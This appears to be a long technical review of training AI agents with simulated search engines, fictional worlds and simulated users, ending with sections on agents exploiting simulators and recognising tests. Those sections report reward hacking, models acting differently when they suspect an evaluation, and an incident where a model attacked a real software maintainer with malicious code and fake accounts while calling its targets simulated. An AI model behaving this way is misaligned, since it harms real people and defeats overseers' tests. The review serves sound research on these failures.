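Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSearch*, trained agents to answer questions with a simulated search engine whose results deteriorate during training. They fine-tuned the simulator on real search results, which a language model had labelled "useful" if they contained enough to answer the query and "noisy" if they did not. Changing that one word in the simulator's prompt then determines which kind of document it writes. When a fraction $t$ of the training is complete, the probability of noisy documents is

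$$p(t)=p_{\text{start}}+\left(p_{\text{end}}-p_{\text{start}}\right)\frac{4^{t}-1}{3},$$

where $p_{\text{start}}$ and $p_{\text{end}}$ are the starting and final probabilities. For a 7-billion-parameter agent, the probability rises from 0 to 0.75 but is only 0.25 at the halfway point. Most of the deterioration therefore comes after the agent has learned to use the search tool.

All the agents used real Google searches when tested on seven sets of questions. A 3-billion-parameter agent answered 34.5 per cent correctly on average after training with a 14-billion-parameter simulator, compared with 32.8 per cent after training with Google. After training with smaller simulators, it scored 33.5 and 30.5 per cent. All six agents that Sun and colleagues tried scored higher after training with the largest simulator than after training with Google, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. The researchers estimate that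 64,000 searches would cost about 587 dollars through a commercial Google service and 71 dollars in computing for the largest simulator.

The prompt included the question and the correct answer, so the simulator could easily write a useful document on any topic, whereas Google might not return one. The agent may have learned more simply because its searches found the answer more reliably.

It is also unclear whether making the results worse during training helped. The 3-billion-parameter agent scored 34.5 per cent with the rising noise schedule and 32.6 per cent when half the results were noisy throughout. But the rising schedule for this agent ended at a noise level of 0.25 and averaged about 0.10, so the agent saw far less noise, which could explain the whole difference. A fair test would compare schedules with the same average noise and include an agent that saw only useful documents.

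### Invented worlds

A simulator that writes about the real world can introduce false statements into an agent's training. In one of the "useful" results that Sun and colleagues publish, the simulator correctly puts Tom Dumoulin second in the 2018 Tour de France but lists Geraint Thomas, who won the race, as third. Their method trains the agent on its own reasoning but not on the text of the documents. That reasoning often restates what the agent has read, so false facts could still enter its weights.

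The Qwen Team tried to avoid this contamination by building 1,000 fictional worlds for *Qwen-AgentWorld* to simulate, each based on a database of 300 to 500 rows. One contains a ranking of smartphones sold in 2029, with real brands and non-existent models. The team generated each question from a database query, so it knew the correct answer. It also checked that the answers could not be found on the real web. When the agent searches, the simulator writes results and pages that agree with the invented facts.

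An agent that remembers a made-up sales figure for 2029 has not learned anything false about current sales. This separation between fiction and fact is weaker when real brands appear, because the agent might still form a mistaken impression of a company. The Qwen Team presents contamination as a risk of simulating a real search engine, but does not measure how much occurs there or in fictional simulations.

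Fiction also keeps the agent from answering from memory. If a question asks for the capital of France, the agent can earn the full reward without searching, and GRPO gives no advantage to attempts that included a search. If the question is about an invented smartphone ranking, the agent has to search. *SearchGym* (2026) uses synthetic data for the same reason.

The Qwen Team tested the trained agents on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks that require collecting a table of facts from the real web. The main score, item F1, combines the share of the agent's cells that are correct with the share of the required cells that it found. It rose from 34.0 to 50.3 for the 35-billion-parameter agent and from 70.1 to 74.0 for a 397-billion-parameter one. A stricter score for whole rows rose from 13.7 to 24.2 for the smaller agent and from 45.7 to 51.7 for the larger one. Practice in an invented world clearly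 carried over to the real web, but it is unknown how much the fiction contributed. The team did not train an agent in an ordinary simulation of search for comparison, and the new tasks may account for much of the gain.

*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) tested the argument about memory more directly. Its fictional worlds consist of articles about invented people and their relationships, generated by fixed rules without a language model. The agent searches these articles to answer questions such as "Who is the sister of a friend of Alice's parent?" Other agents trained on the same number of questions about real Wikipedia articles, with the same algorithm and settings.

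One test pairs questions about the real world with equivalent questions about a made-up copy of it, where memorized facts don't help. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 23.6 on the real questions and 15.6 on the copies. After training in the fictional worlds, it scored 39.1 and 40.6, so the advantage from memory had disappeared. Training on real Wikipedia preserved or widened the gap between the two scores. The effect of fictional training depended on the model. For Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, the gap grew from 7.0 to 8.4 points even after fictional training. Training on real Wikipedia also remained better for tests based on the same 2018 version of Wikipedia.

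Agents can also learn bad habits from fictional worlds. Kabra and colleagues found that training on questions with extra constraints, such as a person's rare attributes, made agents worse at real searches. The agents learned to paste the whole question into a single query, which found the right article because the attribute was unusual. They then stopped breaking questions into steps.

### A comparison with a live search engine

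The Qwen Team's comparison of simulated and real training gives the clearest example of an altered simulation changing an agent's habits. The team trained one copy of the smaller agent in the fictional worlds and another with a live search engine, and compared them over the first 60 training steps. Both copies could run a search, which returned short snippets, or extract the full text of a page. The simulator was instructed to write snippets that "tease information without fully answering".

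Both agents came to search less, from about five searches per task to 3.5. Page extraction rose from 2.5 to 4.0 calls per task for the agent trained in simulation and fell from 2.5 to 1.5 for the agent trained on live search. Real snippets often contained enough information, so the live-search agent learned to skip opening pages, whereas the simulation agent could complete its answers only by opening them. Item F1 on WideSearch reached 50.3 for the simulation agent and 45.6 for the live-search agent.

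It is easier to attribute the change in habits to the simulator than to attribute the difference in scores to it. The two agents must have trained on different questions, because the invented answers do not exist on the live web. The simulated questions may have been better practice for collecting tables, regardless of the snippets.

An agent can also learn to read more pages without such instructions. In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on a local copy of about 32 million real web pages, so no language model wrote the search results. Their one alteration was to delete each page from which a language model had written a question, so the agent had to find the answer elsewhere. During reinforcement learning, the agent opened more pages per task, both in the local copy and in tests on the live web.

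The agent's score on GAIA, a test of general research tasks, rose from 28.2 to 55.6 per cent after it imitated a larger agent, and then to 71.3 per cent after reinforcement learning, compared with 70.9 per cent for the larger agent. Training used 73.2 million searches and page visits, which Qu and colleagues estimate would have cost 59,000 to 243,000 dollars online. *MetaResearcher* (2026) criticises this environment because its pages never change, so agents do not learn to handle new or conflicting information. A developer could instruct a language-model simulator to supply new and conflicting information.

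Whether extra reading is useful caution or wasted effort depends on the task. Opening a page is worthwhile if

$$pV>c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the page corrects or completes the answer, $V$ is the value of that improvement, and $c$ is the cost of opening it. A snippet with a museum's opening hours is usually enough. A snippet with a drug's dosage may leave out who should not take it, and the full page is then worth the delay. WideSearch rewards complete tables and does not penalise extra calls, so its scores include the benefits of reading but not the cost. Qu and colleagues put the time to fetch a live page at 7.9 seconds. At that speed, the 2.5 additional pages that the simulation-trained agent opened would take about 20 seconds per task if it opened them one at a time.

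The Qwen simulator's instructions kept $p$ high for almost every search. An agent that always opens the page then scores as well as one that opens it only when the snippet is incomplete, so training does not favour selective opening. If some simulated snippets answered the question in full and the reward included a small penalty for each page opened, the agent could learn to open pages only when the snippet is incomplete, since it reads the snippet before deciding.

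## Experiments with simulated users and real people

Researchers can run the final test of an agent trained with simulated tools on real tools, as the Qwen Team did. The equivalent test for an agent trained with a simulated user is expensive because it requires real people. Two studies from 2026 recruited 283 and 451 participants. One compared assistants trained with different simulated users. The other kept the agent the same and compared simulated customers with real ones.

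### The user as part of the environment

In a conversation, the agent's action is a message and the observation is the user's reply. If $h_t$ is the conversation up to the user's latest message and $a_t$ is the agent's answer, the next state of the conversation is

$$h_{t+1}=(h_t,\,a_t,\,u_{t+1}),\qquad u_{t+1}\sim P(\,\cdot\mid z,\,h_t,\,a_t).$$

Here $z$ is what the user wants, $u_{t+1}$ is the reply, and $P$ gives the probability of each possible reply. The agent doesn't see $z$ and has to infer it from the messages. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) treat the user as the environment's transition function, the rule that determines which situation the agent faces next. A user simulator replaces $P$ with a different distribution. Suh and colleagues argue that this distribution is nearly deterministic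 when the simulator is a language model prompted to play a user, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

Suppose 60 per cent of real customers' requests lack a detail that the agent needs, but only 5 per cent of simulated customers' requests do. An agent that never asks for missing details, and fails whenever one is missing, can succeed on 95 per cent of tasks in simulation but only 40 per cent with people. Training with the simulated customers would rarely reward it for asking.

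*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured how much the choice of simulated user matters by running the same agent, GPT-5.5, on 375 customer-service tasks and changing only the model that played the customer. Across seven simulated customers, the agent's average score ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 per cent. The customers' most common fault was volunteering information too early, such as a name and phone number in the opening message. This changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call. In training, the agent would earn full reward for such a conversation while getting less practice at finding things out.

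### Training with role-play and with real messages

Suh and colleagues trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, in simulated conversations of up to five turns, with the larger Qwen2.5-14B playing the user. In the simplest version, the researchers prompted the larger model to act as a person with a particular aim, such as making a text more concise. In another version, they first fine-tuned it on the users' messages from about 269,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with OpenAI's chat models.

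The assistants otherwise had the same training. Two language-model judges were given the user's aim and scored each finished conversation from 0 to 10, and GRPO used the average score as the reward. Each training run used roughly 100,000 simulated conversations. Below, the "role-play assistant" is the one trained with the prompted user, and the "WildChat assistant" is the one trained with the fine-tuned user.

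The 283 participants each worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants. On each of at least five turns they saw both replies side by side, picked the one they preferred and continued from it. With ties counted as half a win, the role-play assistant won 50.6 per cent of comparisons with the untrained assistant (95 per cent confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9), so participants showed no clear preference for either. The WildChat assistant won 58.1 per cent of comparisons with the untrained assistant (54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3 per cent with the role-play assistant (53.4 to 61.1).

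Participants' comments suggest what had changed. They often described the WildChat assistant as personal and attentive to context, though some found its responses too long or too literary. Participants liked the role-play assistant's complete drafts and clean structure but often called it stiff.

The comparison with people is flawed because the two simulated users differed in more than fine-tuning. During training, the role-playing user wrote its own opening messages, while the fine-tuned user always started from a real one. Suh and colleagues also trained assistants with two better role-playing users, one that started from real opening messages and one that added personas, but participants did not try those assistants. The study with people therefore shows that the fine-tuned user was better than the most common kind of role-playing user, but not whether it was better than the best kind.

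The study had other limits. The assistants were small, and all the tasks involved writing in English. The researchers trained only one assistant per simulator, so the confidence intervals do not reflect variation between training runs. Each conversation continued from the preferred reply, so neither assistant controlled a whole conversation. If one asked a useful question early on, the other might also have benefited.

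### Scores with other simulated users

Suh and colleagues also paired each assistant with simulated users that were not used in its training. The table gives the judges' scores out of 100, along with results on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations. Each WildBench task has a checklist of about eleven requirements, and three judge models check which ones a reply meets.

| User in training | Score with role-playing user | Score with fine-tuned user | WildBench requirements met | WildBench wins over untrained | Wins over untrained with people |
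|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 68.5 | 60.9 | 51.1% | – | – |
| Role-play | 88.5 | 72.9 | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play, real opening message | 87.6 | 78.2 | 56.6% | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-play, real opening message and personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | 57.7% | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned on WildChat | 88.7 | 82.5 | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The role-play assistant improved from 68.5 to 88.5 with the user it trained with, but reached only 72.9 with the fine-tuned user, while the WildChat assistant reached 82.5. Part of the role-play assistant's 15.6-point drop occurs because the fine-tuned user is harder to satisfy, since the untrained assistant also scored 7.6 points lower with it. The other 8 points are improvement that did not carry over to the new user.

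The WildChat assistant also did at least as well as the others with every role-playing user, so training with a harder user did not make it worse with easy ones. It scored 82.8 with a second fine-tuned user, which was trained on later WildChat conversations with different OpenAI models. The next-best assistant, trained with personas, scored 76.8.

Testing an assistant with several simulated users is much cheaper than recruiting people, and here it ranked the three assistants that people tried in the same order as people did. However, it overstated the benefit of training. Even with the fine-tuned user, the role-play assistant scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, yet people saw no improvement. The scores came from the same two judges that supplied the training reward, so changing the simulated user could not show how much of the gain depended on the judges. Some of the 12 points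 may therefore reflect the judges' preferences, but the results may also differ because the simulated conversations covered more kinds of task than the study with people.

WildBench may also favour the WildChat assistant, because the benchmark's tasks come from the same collection as the fine-tuned user's training data. The assistant's win rate over the untrained one was 68.4 per cent on WildBench but 58.1 per cent with people, even though people tested it on writing, where it had its largest advantage on WildBench. It met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the role-play assistant in creative writing, but the two did not differ significantly in mathematics or programming.

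### Personas, conversation length and training without a simulator

Real opening messages and personas both made the role-playing user more useful. The personas included an impatient user, one who often made typing errors, and one who asked for things the assistant could not do. All rollouts in a GRPO group had the same persona, because otherwise an assistant could receive a low advantage just because its user was difficult. Even with personas, the assistant trained with the role-playing user lost 58.5 per cent of its WildBench comparisons with the WildChat assistant.

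The difference between assistants also grew as conversations went on. With the fine-tuned user, scores fell in later turns, faster for an assistant trained with role-play and real opening messages than for the WildChat assistant. With a role-playing user, scores stayed almost flat because its cooperative follow-ups made later turns no harder, so testing only with that user would have missed the decline. With people, the WildChat assistant's win rate tended to rise in later turns, but this trend is uncertain because there were only about 90 participants per pair of assistants.

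Another experiment weakens the case for simulating users at all. Suh and colleagues trained an assistant to write single replies to real WildChat conversations, using the same judges but no simulated user. It met 61.0 per cent of WildBench requirements, against the WildChat assistant's 61.5, and beat all three assistants trained with role-playing users in at least 57 per cent of comparisons. WildBench suits this method because it also asks for one reply to a fixed conversation. In full simulated conversations, the WildChat assistant scored 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100 higher than this one. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from real users' messages, which a developer can use without a simulator.

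Suh and colleagues found that the simulators ranked in the same order with an even smaller assistant. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues partly repeated the comparison in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), using simulated users with 4 billion parameters. Their assistant met 28.8 per cent of WildBench requirements before training, 39.8 per cent after training with a prompted user and 40.6 per cent after training with a fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned user's advantage was thus 0.8 points, compared with 5.1 points in the closest experiment by Suh and colleagues, which used an assistant of the same size and also started from real opening messages. The advantage may therefore depend on the simulated user's size or on details of the training.

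Fine-tuning a simulated user can also help for reasons other than making it more humanlike. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, trained an assistant to edit documents over several turns and scored its final text by its overlap with a reference version. The assistant scored 32.2 before this training, 26.1 after training with a prompted user, and 34.6 after training with a fine-tuned one. The fine-tuning examples came from a much larger language model playing the user, not from people. Wang and colleagues report that prompted users tend to accept wrong answers or give away the right one, so a simulator that avoids these faults could train an assistant better without being more humanlike.

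### Simulated and real customers

Unlike writing help, customer service has a fixed goal, and its agents also use tools. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied this setting with τ-bench, the earlier version of τ²-Bench. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 airline and shop tasks, following the written instructions a simulated customer would normally receive. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

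The agent succeeded on 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and on up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models than with people. One example, the return of an air purifier, shows why. When the agent asked for identification, the human customer typed only a name and postcode, had to correct them after an error, and later could not say which order was involved, so the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, mentioned at once that it didn't have the order number, and finished in three turns.

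Across all tasks, 29 per cent of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its messages, compared with 15 per cent for people. When the agent made a mistake, simulated customers often suggested another approach, while people were more likely to complain.

A simulated customer can lower an agent's success rate without being realistic. The agent succeeded less often with each of four models specially trained to simulate users or sound human than it did with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models' difficulty in following the role instructions. One of the four, UserLM-8B, was trained on WildChat, like the fine-tuned simulated user of Suh and colleagues. UserLM-8B gave 4.8 names, numbers or other identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service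 agent. Training on real messages from general conversations evidently does not prepare a model to play every kind of user.

Simulated customers also rated the agent differently from real people. After each conversation, the participants filled in a survey, and language models answered the same questions. GPT-5.1, which Zhou and colleagues examined most closely, rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55 per cent of the scale's range, and its overall performance higher by 18 per cent. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. If a developer used such ratings as a reward, an agent that people found robotic could still score well.

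The benchmark's reward, which checks the final database, did not match people's judgments either. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6 per cent of conversations that earned no reward, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those that earned it. Not all of these disagreements are errors in the reward, since a customer may be happy with a refund that company policy forbids. But neither the database check nor a simulated customer's rating can replace a real customer's opinion.

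Zhou and colleagues tested how simulated customers affect evaluation but did not train agents with them. They measured the training–deployment gap for a fixed policy, which reached 14.2 points with the most generous simulator. Suh and colleagues found that after a policy has adapted to its simulated user, a large gain in simulation can bring no detectable gain with people. Together, the studies show that success with a role-playing user is weak evidence of success with people, whether in testing a finished agent or training a new one. The two effects may not simply add up, because one study used customer service and the other used writing. A direct test would train customer-service agents with both kinds of simulated user and then give them to real customers.

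### Why a larger simulator need not be more human

In experiments by Suh and colleagues, replacing the role-playing simulated user with the newer and larger Qwen3-32B brought no significant improvement. The assistant trained with it met 59.2 per cent of WildBench requirements, compared with 57.7 per cent before. Size did help when the simulated users were fine-tuned. Assistants trained with versions of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7, 61.5 and 64.8 per cent, though only the largest version was clearly better than the others.

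This is probably because the two kinds of simulator have learned different things. Developers train chat models to write clear, complete and helpful messages, and larger models generally do this better. A prompt can tell such a model to be vague or impatient, but its training still makes it tend to give good answers. Fine-tuning on real conversations trains a model to predict messages that people wrote, including short, careless and badly spelled ones. A larger model can predict these messages more accurately. In experiments by Suh and colleagues, perplexity on unseen conversations was 4.85 for the 7-billion-parameter simulated user and 4.01 for the 32-billion-parameter one (lower perplexity means better prediction).

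Naous and colleagues found the same pattern in the messages themselves when they compared ten statistical properties of simulated and human text, scoring a perfect match as 1. Prompted models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters scored 0.59, 0.51 and 0.51, while fine-tuned models of the same sizes scored 0.75, 0.77 and 0.86. In the customer-service study, Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, task outcomes and feedback into one index. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, but the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. OpenAI's models were an exception, as their scores generally rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 to 73.5 for GPT-5.1.

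Better prompts have had mixed results. Suh and colleagues improved their assistants by using personas. But when Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did and used even more dashes than before. In search, *AutoSim* (2026) reports that a prompted model wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8, and that changing the model's weights closed a gap that prompting could not.

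A simulated user needs to stay on task as well as sound human. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) counted a simulated conversation as valid if it ended properly, conveyed at least 80 per cent of the user's requirements, avoided basic faults such as repetition, and passed as human with at least one of three detectors. GPT-5.6-Sol stayed on task but passed as human in only 10.2 per cent of conversations. The fine-tuned user from Suh and colleagues sounded more natural but often strayed, and only 14.1 per cent of its conversations were valid. It had still succeeded as a training partner without following the user's aim closely, perhaps because open-ended writing allows digressions. An airline task, by contrast, would be impossible if the simulated customer forgot which flight to cancel.

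Gul and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter simulated user with reinforcement learning, rewarding both qualities. They retrained one detector every 25 steps because the simulator quickly learned to evade a fixed one by writing longer messages over fewer turns. The resulting model, UserLM-2.0, produced valid conversations 46.2 per cent of the time, far more often than much larger prompted models.

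## Evidence that agents exploit simulators or recognise tests

An agent can exploit its simulator by earning reward through the simulator's errors, as the airline agent does when it cancels bookings without checking the fare rules. It can also recognise that it is in training or under test and behave differently than it would in real use.

An agent can exploit a simulator without recognising that it is in one. The airline agent would skip the check on a real booking too, and would often fail. An agent that recognised the simulator could skip the check only in simulation, so its behaviour there would be a poor guide to its behaviour on the real site.

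### Fireballs in a simulated game

The best-known case of exploitation predates language-model agents. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent on a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). One neural network learned from 10,000 games of random play to compress each frame into 64 numbers. Another learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for the controller that survived longest inside these predictions.

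In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing in some games. When a fireball began to form, the controller could move so that it vanished. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller chose each move by multiplying its inputs by only 1,088 adjustable weights, so it almost certainly had no representation of being in a simulation. The search kept these movements because they scored well.

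To make such tricks harder to find, Ha and Schmidhuber made the predictions more random by raising a setting called the temperature. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
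| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random moves scored 210 in the real game, so the agents trained at the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful. But their scores don't reliably measure exploitation. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did, so almost any policy would have scored close to the maximum in the simulator without the agent having to find a flaw.

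Adding randomness brought the fireballs back and made the tricks less reliable. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulated game was harder than the real one, and the agent scored higher in the real game than in training, which is what roboticists hope for from domain randomisation. At 1.30, the simulation became too hard to learn from, and both scores fell.

A language-model agent usually sees only the simulator's text, so it has less information to exploit than the Doom controller, which also received the internal state of the predicting network. Ha and Schmidhuber compare having that access to seeing the game engine's memory. But a language-model agent acts by writing free text, so it can try far more actions than the Doom controller, which moved left or right.

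*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the Doom case in a collection of surprising behaviour from across machine learning and concludes that such behaviour is commonplace. Anecdotes can't show how often such behaviour occurs, though, because researchers rarely write up runs in which nothing surprising happened.

### A predictable simulated customer

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that agents exploit a language-model simulator. The agents handle requests such as booking business travel. Ordinary code runs the database and enforces the company's rules, and a program computes the reward by comparing the database with the correct final version. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 simulates only the customer. The agent therefore can't exploit a lenient grader, but it might learn to phrase questions so that the simulated customer gives extra hints.

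The researchers trained two 32-billion-parameter agents, one with the simulated customer's temperature set to 0.1 and the other with it set to 1.0. At a low temperature, a language model nearly always picks its most probable next word, so the customer's replies become predictable. The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and reached them sooner.

That result proves little by itself, because a predictable customer is easier to serve whether or not the agent exploits anything. The tests on τ²-Bench are more informative. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, the agent trained at low temperature kept its high scores throughout training. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, the same agent's score on shop tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained at high temperature stayed stable or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook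 the low-temperature agent.

The agent trained at low temperature had clearly adapted to one model's way of playing a customer. Zeng and colleagues call this "user-simulator hacking", but they infer it from the curves without showing a conversation in which the agent draws out a hint. Ordinary overfitting would produce similar curves if the agent got worse at handling phrasing it no longer saw in training. GPT-4.1 is also simulating a customer, so the experiment does not measure performance with people.

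The finding also affects the paper's main result. Reinforcement learning with the high-temperature customer raised the main 32-billion-parameter agent from 62.7 to 79.5 per cent on τ²-Bench, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing, which makes the test easier than one with a different simulator. Many of the competing agents' scores come from tests with GPT-4.1 as the customer. Much of the gain is probably real, because the high-temperature agent in the smaller experiment did well with both customers.

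### Whether a model can predict its simulator's verdict

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied whether reinforcement learning leads a model to find loopholes in regulations, and tried to rule out exploitation of the simulator. In each of 72 simulated settings, the agent writes a plan, such as a way to buy the cheapest airline ticket. Gemini 3 Flash identifies the actions in the plan, applies written rules that the agent cannot see, and calculates a score.

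Thirty-two of the settings reproduce real regulations as they stood before lawmakers or regulators closed known loopholes. The trained agent's plans used the loopholes closed by 61 per cent of the later amendments. However, the agent may have learned what Gemini scores highly rather than how to find flaws in the rules.

To test this, the researchers collected 441 pairs of plans from the 32 settings. Both plans in a pair answered the same prompt at the same stage of training, but only one had earned a positive score. The researchers showed the policy model each pair in both orders and asked it which plan would score higher.

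The model was right in 53.7 per cent of 882 answers, where guessing would give 50. It was right 66.0 per cent of the time when the successful plan came first and 41.5 per cent when it came second, so most of its apparent skill in the first case was a preference for whichever plan came first.

This is evidence against one kind of exploitation, in which the model uses knowledge of the simulator's preferences to write plans that suit them. It does not rule out exploitation learned by trial and error. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely whether or not the model can explain why it scored well, and the Doom controller could not have answered questions about its simulator.

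Comparing plans in pairs also misses some errors. If the agent had learned a phrase that Gemini always overrates, both plans in a pair might contain it, and the comparison would not expose the overrating. It is also unclear from the description of the check whether the model that answered had its original or its trained weights.

The inference would also contradict the paper's main finding, that the model learned to exploit the rules. A plan's score depends on the regulation as well as on Gemini's habits, so the model was also unable to predict which plan would succeed under the rules. If that inability showed that it had not learned to exploit the simulator, it would also show that it had not learned to exploit the rules.

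The match with real amendments is better evidence, because a quirk of Gemini's scoring would be unlikely to lead the agent to loopholes that regulators later closed. Gemini also judged the matches, but people agreed with it on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. However, the same number of plans sampled from the untrained model matched 54 per cent of the amendments, so most of the matches do not depend on training.

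Liu and colleagues also had people check how Gemini translated plans into actions. The annotators accepted 89.8 per cent of its translations overall. Both annotators accepted the translation for 74 per cent of the 46 plans in which Gemini recorded any action. Training could still favour plans that Gemini mistranslates. Scoring the same plans with a second simulator would test this more directly.

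The invalid solutions that the programming agent submitted in *SWE-World* are a clearer case of exploitation, because the researchers could see both what the agent did and what the simulator got wrong.

### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before their release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended.

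That figure counts cases in which the model raised the possibility of a test, whether or not it concluded that it was being tested or acted on the suspicion. It does not measure how often the model raises the possibility in ordinary use. A model that suspected a test in every conversation would score 100 per cent without being able to tell tests from real tasks.

Anthropic has come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from Anthropic's behavioural audits. A judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos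 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic's report does not estimate how much the behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse.

In a small experiment, peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when told it was in a test. The task was designed to tempt the model to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment covered a single task and took a couple of days, and telling a model about a test is different from the model detecting one.

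*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, examined how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so recognising a test does not necessarily make a model look better. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured had a large effect. Success rates shifted in opposite directions depending on whether the agent was given the correct objective or an incorrect one.

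The two results may be compatible, because the line given to Fable 5.2 mentioned both the test and what it measured. A model's idea of what earns a good mark may therefore matter more than whether it recognises the test. Hsu and Arnesen also found the largest gaps in the models that most often stated an incorrect objective.

### Real people described as simulated

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 treated real people as part of a simulation. AISI had asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with access to the real internet switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept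 the code. It described the people it was targeting as simulated. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether this mistaken belief caused the attack. They took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, with simulated replies to its tool calls, and separately asked it about the target.

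With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. The model's answers about the maintainer therefore did not determine its actions, and the instruction reduced attacks far more than the evidence did.

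The model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. Every justification that Järviniemi and colleagues classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had simply been confused, it would probably also have made some invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. The researchers favour the explanation that the model reached its conclusion because it allowed the model to continue with the task.

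The follow-up tests were simulated, so a model that noticed this would have had reason to think that nobody would be harmed. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from them because it showed too much awareness of the simulation. The original incident does not have this weakness, because its target was real.

Attacks occurred alongside the belief that the target was simulated, but models that suspected an alignment evaluation generally did not attack, so the two beliefs may have opposite effects. Järviniemi and colleagues think that suspicion of an evaluation may partly explain why the newer Opus 5.5 behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or greater awareness of tests.

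### Whether simulated training teaches recognition

None of these investigations compares models with different amounts of simulated training, so a link between such training and recognition is a hypothesis. The incident does not establish a link either, because the investigation did not examine how Mythos 5 was trained.

Simulators do differ from real environments in ways that an agent could detect. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be in either, and let $D$ be the total variation between the complete transcripts that the two produce. The best possible guess about which one it is in will be right with probability

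$$\frac{1+D}{2}.$$

With a total variation of 0.01 at each step, $D$ is at most 0.395 after 50 steps, so even the best possible detector would be right at most about 70 per cent of the time. But the 0.01 counts only differences that affect the task's outcome. A detector could also use the style of an error message or an implausibly tidy customer record, so a simulator can be accurate enough for training and still be easy to recognise.

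Whether training rewards recognition depends on the mix of experience. The airline example gives these success rates, with the last column showing the average when half the training is real:

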